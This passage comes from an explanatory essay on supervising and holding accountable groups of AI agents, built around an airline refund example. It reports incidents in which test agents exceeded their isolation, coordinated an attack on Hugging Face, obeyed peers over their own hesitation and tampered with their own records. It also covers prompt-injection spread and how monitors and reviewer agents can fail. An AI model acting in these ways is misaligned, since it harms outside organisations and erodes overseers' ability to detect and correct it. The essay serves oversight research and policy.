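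The government received notice 83 days after the access. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the access for about the first 54 days. It found out through a retrospective review of billions of runs, which followed the discovery that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Better monitoring could shorten that delay, but the other 29 days resulted from a human decision. At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice. He apologised and said it was better to inform people "even with partial information."

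Kwon also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The first part of accountability, an identifiable party, therefore depended on OpenAI coming forward. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where it waited almost 36 hours. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explained that staff had treated the matter as a technical problem and contacted their technical counterparts.

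Services Australia, the organisation affected, also had reasons to keep the breach quiet. On 18 September, its security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. He may only have wanted time to finish securing the system. But if companies had to report such incidents only to the organisations affected, both sides could agree to keep them from the public. Requiring companies to report to an independent body as well would make this harder.

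The parliamentary committee could question OpenAI in public but could not make its chief executive, Sam Altman, attend in person. He declined, and Kwon came instead. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable." Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that a separate Senate inquiry had asked Altman to appear. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and began considering whether the agent's access had broken Australian law. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

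OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training, and that this allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. Its search for older incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar access to Australian government sites. That is reassuring if the search was good, but the committee could not check the search independently.

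### Liability, insurance and outside audit

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a comparison. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost *B* is lower than the expected harm it would prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is its size. Suppose the airline's agents cancel the wrong person's booking once in 10,000 cancellations, at a cost to that person of $800. The expected harm is eight cents per cancellation. If a two-cent check would prevent it, skipping the check is negligent, but if the check costs 20 cents, it isn't.

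The best argument for a negligence rule is that it rewards care. A company that takes every sensible precaution doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has less reason to abandon a useful service. But the victim usually has to prove what a careful company would have done, and agents are too new for a settled standard to exist. The FCA's examples may help create one in finance.

Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm even if it was careful. The airline would still skip the 20-cent check, but it would compensate the passenger who lost her seat. It would also have a reason to consider whether an agent should handle cancellations at all, since each cancellation the agent handles adds eight cents of expected compensation. The case for strict liability is strongest when the victim is a stranger to the company. Services Australia, for example, had no contract with OpenAI,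 hadn't chosen to use the agent, and couldn't inspect its training.

Even so, strict liability might have done little to shorten the 29-day delay. OpenAI reported no evidence that its agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information, so a court might have awarded little compensation. A company that expects to pay for every incident it reports may even report them more slowly. The law should probably set a separate deadline for giving notice, with a penalty for missing it.

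The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends a form of strict liability to software. It applies to defective products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so it wouldn't help the customer who is missing $772.20.

Neither kind of liability compensates anyone if the responsible company can't pay. Insurance can, and an insurer also has a reason to charge careless companies more or refuse to cover an agent that can make payments without a limit. The FCA recommends that financial firms consider cyber insurance. But agents are harder to insure because many companies use the same few models. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies and each has an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, it can expect about ten claims, or $10 million, and will rarely receive more than 20. If all 1,000 instead depend on one model,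 with a 1% chance of a fault costing each of them $1 million, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion at once.

Liability and insurance mostly deal with harm after it happens. Outside auditors can find a weakness before it causes harm and test claims that the public otherwise has to take on trust. The usual objection is that the company chooses and pays its auditor, who may want to be hired again. A regulator could assign auditors instead, though the auditors would still need access to private traces.

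A random sample of traces can easily miss rare incidents, so the auditor could instead plant simulated incidents among the records and count how many the company's own search finds. If the search misses half of them, the company's report of no real incidents is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

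## What changes when there are many agents

The airline can investigate a disputed refund by reading the conversation, but it can't do this for every refund as its system of agents grows. The system can grow in three ways. The airline can run more copies of one agent, such as a refund agent for each of 300 conversations. It can add different agents, perhaps for luggage, seats and complaints. Or its existing agents can interact more, with one another or with the agents of banks and customers.

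Adding copies of an agent repeats the same mistake, adding different agents creates new combinations of permissions, and adding interaction lets mistakes spread from one agent to another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect networks to become larger, faster and denser as agents take over human roles, because software is easy to copy, works quickly and can connect to many other systems.

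### How many agents companies have

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the agents companies use. The business-software company SAP uses the term "agent sprawl" for companies that create, deploy or connect agents faster than they can inventory and control them. In a survey by its own LeanIX unit, 98% of companies had either deployed agents or planned to, and fewer than half could see an inventory of them. SAP has a commercial interest in these results because it sells software for managing agents.

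SAP also cites a forecast by Gartner, a technology advisory firm, that the average Fortune 500 company worldwide will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028. The figure's meaning depends heavily on what counts as an agent. The airline has three agents if it counts designs, but 900 if it counts every copy running when 300 simultaneous conversations each use all three.

### Three refunds on one booking

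For some rules, but not all, verifying each agent separately is enough to verify the whole system. For example, if every agent looks up a booking before refunding it, then every refund in the system follows a lookup.

Rule 3 is different. Suppose three passengers share a $1,200 booking, and each asks for a refund in a separate conversation. Three copies of the refund agent each pay $400. Each payment is below the $500 limit, so each agent passes its check, but together they pay $1,200 without anyone's approval. If *x*ᵢ is the amount agent *i* pays, the checks establish that

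*x*₁ ≤ 500, *x*₂ ≤ 500 and *x*₃ ≤ 500

and all that follows about the total is

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ 1,500

With 100 copies, the guaranteed ceiling would be $50,000.

Different agents can also break a rule together. Suppose one agent can change the card on a booking, and another can pay refunds to whichever card is on the booking. Neither can send the airline's money to a stranger's card alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. Let cl(*A*) be everything a group of agents can eventually do starting from the capabilities in *A*. If doing *f* requires both *u*₁ and *u*₂, and nothing else, then neither cl({*u*₁}) nor cl({*u*₂}) contains *f*, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) does.

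Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. About 43% of 900 tool-using runs from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This shows that such combinations are common, but not how often they are dangerous. (Spera works for a company that has filed a provisional patent on the method.)

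Spera's method would miss the three refunds because it records only which capabilities a group has, and three copies of an agent have the same capabilities as one. An airline would need to check both what its agents can do together and how much of it they can do.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a good defense of verifying agents one at a time. The proof for each agent can include assumptions about the others. For example, it might show that the refund agent keeps a booking's unapproved refunds within $500, provided that no other agent pays refunds on that booking. The argument is then valid, but someone has to make the assumption true, and testing the refund agent alone can't do that.

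Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue more broadly that no algorithm can predict the safety of every agent that can run any program. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires knowing whether the first program will finish, which no algorithm can determine for every program. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can determine this, but the computation can still be impractical. The proof is a good reason not to let a refund agent run arbitrary code. It is less of an obstacle to enforcing a spending limit, because software can add up payments without predicting what any agent will do.

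### A shared limit and what it costs

The remedy is to keep the total in one place and make every agent reserve money there before paying:

```
reserve(booking, amount), as one indivisible step:
    if paid[booking] + amount > 500:   return "ask a person"
    paid[booking] = paid[booking] + amount
    return "go ahead"
```

The first agent reserves $400. The second would bring the total to $800, so it has to ask an employee, and so does the third. The comparison and the addition happen in one step, which avoids the mistake in the LangGraph example, where two $280 refunds both started from a total of zero.

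The drawback is that agents that used to work independently now depend on a common record. If the record is unavailable, refunds stop. If an agent reserves $400 and crashes before paying, the reservation stays until something releases it, and the next passenger's refund request goes to an employee unnecessarily.

Suppose the airline also wants to limit its total refunds. It runs 1,000 copies of the refund agent, each paying about ten refunds an hour, averaging $420. That comes to $4.2 million an hour, so it sets a limit of $5 million. If updating the total takes five milliseconds, one record could handle 720,000 refunds an hour. It needs to handle only 10,000, so the delay matters little here.

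The airline could avoid the common record by giving each copy its own allowance of $5,000 an hour. But if customers arrive at random, about 30% of the copies will get at least 12 refund requests in an hour and use up their allowance, even though the airline as a whole is well within its limit. A shared limit leaves less of the allowance unused but requires the copies to coordinate.

### Too many combinations to test

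The airline might instead test how its agents behave together. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500. At 300 test runs per pair, ten agents require 13,500 runs and 1,000 agents require about 150 million.

The number of different kinds of pair depends on whether the system grew by adding copies or new designs. If the 1,000 agents are copies of three designs, there are only six kinds of pair, including pairs of identical copies, but if all 1,000 have different designs, every pair is a different kind.

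Even testing every pair might not be enough. If the three refunds were $200 each, any two would total $400 and pass, but all three would total $600. Software engineers have long faced faults that appear only in particular combinations, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to combinatorial interaction testing as a method for finding them. One test can cover many combinations at once, but covering each combination only once gives little evidence about rare failures.

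The airline can reduce the number of pairs it has to test by limiting which agents may contact each other. If each of 1,000 agents can exchange messages with only five others, there are at most 2,500 pairs. But the three refund agents affected one another only through the booking and never exchanged a message, so testing the permitted pairs would have missed the problem.

Connecting protocols can also create combinations that nobody has tested. *AgentRFC* (2026) gives the example of a tool server that quietly forwards requests to a second server. The client trusts the first server and therefore also trusts the second, which it has never checked.

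### One mistake, many copies

Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so many agents run on the same ones. Hammond and colleagues warn that such agents may share flaws, biases and security weaknesses. Using different models may not fully solve this, since their training data often overlap.

Suppose a model update makes the airline's cancellation agents treat partly used bookings as unused. If 1,000 copies each handle ten cancellations an hour, and one booking in 50 is partly used, they will wrongly cancel 200 bookings an hour. An employee with the same misunderstanding, working at the same rate, would wrongly cancel one every five hours, and a colleague might correct her before she made a second mistake.

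Hammond and colleagues suggest gradual updates, a mix of models, and monitoring for correlated behaviour. If the airline gave the update to ten copies first, those ten would make only two wrong cancellations an hour. Updating gradually is probably the cheapest of the three measures. A second model would limit the damage from a fault in the first, but the airline would have to test both.

### How errors and instructions spread

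Agents can also pass mistakes to one another. In a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and answered the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to below 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite.

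Both models are old, and asking for a humorous version encourages changes, so an agent should lose much less information when it hands over a refund case. The airline's agents also look up each booking themselves instead of relying on one another's summaries. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) similarly recommends sending the original context along with an agent's output, because one unreliable agent can mislead all the others.

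Injected instructions can spread faster, because an agent that follows one may pass it on. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which a single malicious image could affect a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, for example, it takes ten steps to reach 1,000 agents and only 20 to reach a million.

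An imperfect filter can therefore be enough to stop an attack from spreading. Suppose each affected agent passes a malicious instruction to two others on average. A filter that blocks 60% of these messages reduces the average to 0.8, so the spread dies out after reaching about five agents (1/(1 − 0.8) = 5). The same filter would protect a single agent poorly, since 40% of attacks would get through. But an attacker who learns to get past the filter could restart the spread.

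### A simulated market of agents

Agents can also produce bad results together without passing on false information. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents bought on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents searched for businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

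They scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is the value to the customer of getting what she wants, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets all her requirements and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* to twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average and the agent finds a suitable one for $9, the customer gains $11. If the agent pays $9 at a restaurant without the parking she needs, she loses $9.

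When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. With ordinary search in the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced it by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

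The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but in their own figures for GPT-4.1 with contractors, the agents accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5.

A customer whose agent takes the first suitable offer may be satisfied. But if most agents do this, a business can gain more by answering faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices. The researchers predict that businesses will compete on speed in this way, but they didn't observe it because the simulated businesses couldn't learn from earlier sales.

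Some models also resisted dishonest sellers better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by fake credentials, invented reviews and injected instructions, while injected instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better on all these tests.

A test of one agent with three offers would probably reveal the bias towards first offers, and would take far fewer resources than simulating a market. A simulation is more useful for studying the consequences of the bias, such as whether prices rise once every buyer has it. According to Hammond and colleagues, the main difficulty is making a simulation realistic enough to predict anything but simple enough to run and analyse.

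### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

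The incident shows why supervising each agent separately is not enough. According to METR, the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, so a test of one agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents also adopted one another's goals. One agent paused because its next action seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents refused to take part, but the attack continued without them. A high refusal rate among individual agents therefore doesn't guarantee that a group will stop.

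OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but for the review OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident, so a different kind of incident may be harder to detect.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An internal team had observed agents communicating in late May, but according to OpenAI, this wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. Better monitoring of agents would not have helped if the alerts had stayed within one team.

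### Supervising the whole group

The table compares five ways to supervise a group on three of the problems above.

| Measure | Three $400 refunds | Faulty model update | Spreading instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared limit | sends the second and third to a person | caps the money lost | caps the money lost |
| Separation of agents | no help | no help | can stop the spread |
| Population statistics | help only if counted per booking | detect a large change quickly | help if the totals change |
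| Sampled audits | help only if sampled by booking | find common errors | find it once many agents are affected |
| AI reviewers | can find it if they see all three runs | may share the misunderstanding | may be influenced by what they read |

**Shared limits** have the clearest logic, because the total can't exceed the limit if every payment goes through the record. But someone has to choose in advance which total to limit. A limit per booking doesn't stop a customer from splitting a claim across four bookings. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious but untested form of group control, in which agents trade inside a closed or partly closed market with audits, reputations and human oversight.

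**Separation** failed in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they could reach one another through a shared service. OpenAI is now building stricter isolation, which may work better. But separation can't replace a shared limit, since the three refund agents overspent without communicating.

**Population statistics** get more useful as the number of agents grows. Suppose a faulty update makes each refund agent pay 11 refunds an hour instead of 10. Nobody would notice this in one agent, whose hourly count normally varies by about three. Across 1,000 agents, the total rises from 10,000 to 11,000, while its normal variation is only about 100 if customers act independently. A storm that grounds every plane would also raise the total, so the increase shows that something changed but not whether an agent made a mistake. OpenAI's evidence for this approach comes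 from a retrospective review of a training run, which found that severe unauthorised communication had become more common as the run progressed.

**Sampled audits** work better for widespread behaviour than for rare mistakes. If OpenAI's tests involved 30,000 agents, a random sample of 100 complete runs would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of the 1,200 that communicated. The reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem early enough to act. In the case of the three refunds, each run looks correct by itself, so the airline's auditor would have to sample bookings rather than runs, and read every run that affected the selected booking.

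AI reviewers are hard to avoid at this scale. METR's investigation covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The three investigators had six days on site, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

These agents made the investigation possible but were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, a reviewer did not make clear that an action was malicious, and a second reviewer suggested that, because other agents had approved the action, the first may have exaggerated the problem.

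About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the reviewers. METR found no evidence that the reviewers lied, but said it couldn't rule this out. It also found that some agents had tampered with parts of their own records, so even a perfect reviewer could have been misled. A different model might not share the same errors, but METR didn't compare models. METR found that better instructions helped somewhat.

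Detection also has to lead to action before too much harm occurs. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a fault made the airline's 1,000 agents pay every refund twice, they would overpay by $2.1 million in those 30 minutes. The $5 million hourly limit would stop them only after about 36 minutes. A limit of $850,000 every ten minutes would still allow normal refunds but stop the faulty payments after about six minutes, with roughly $425,000 overpaid.
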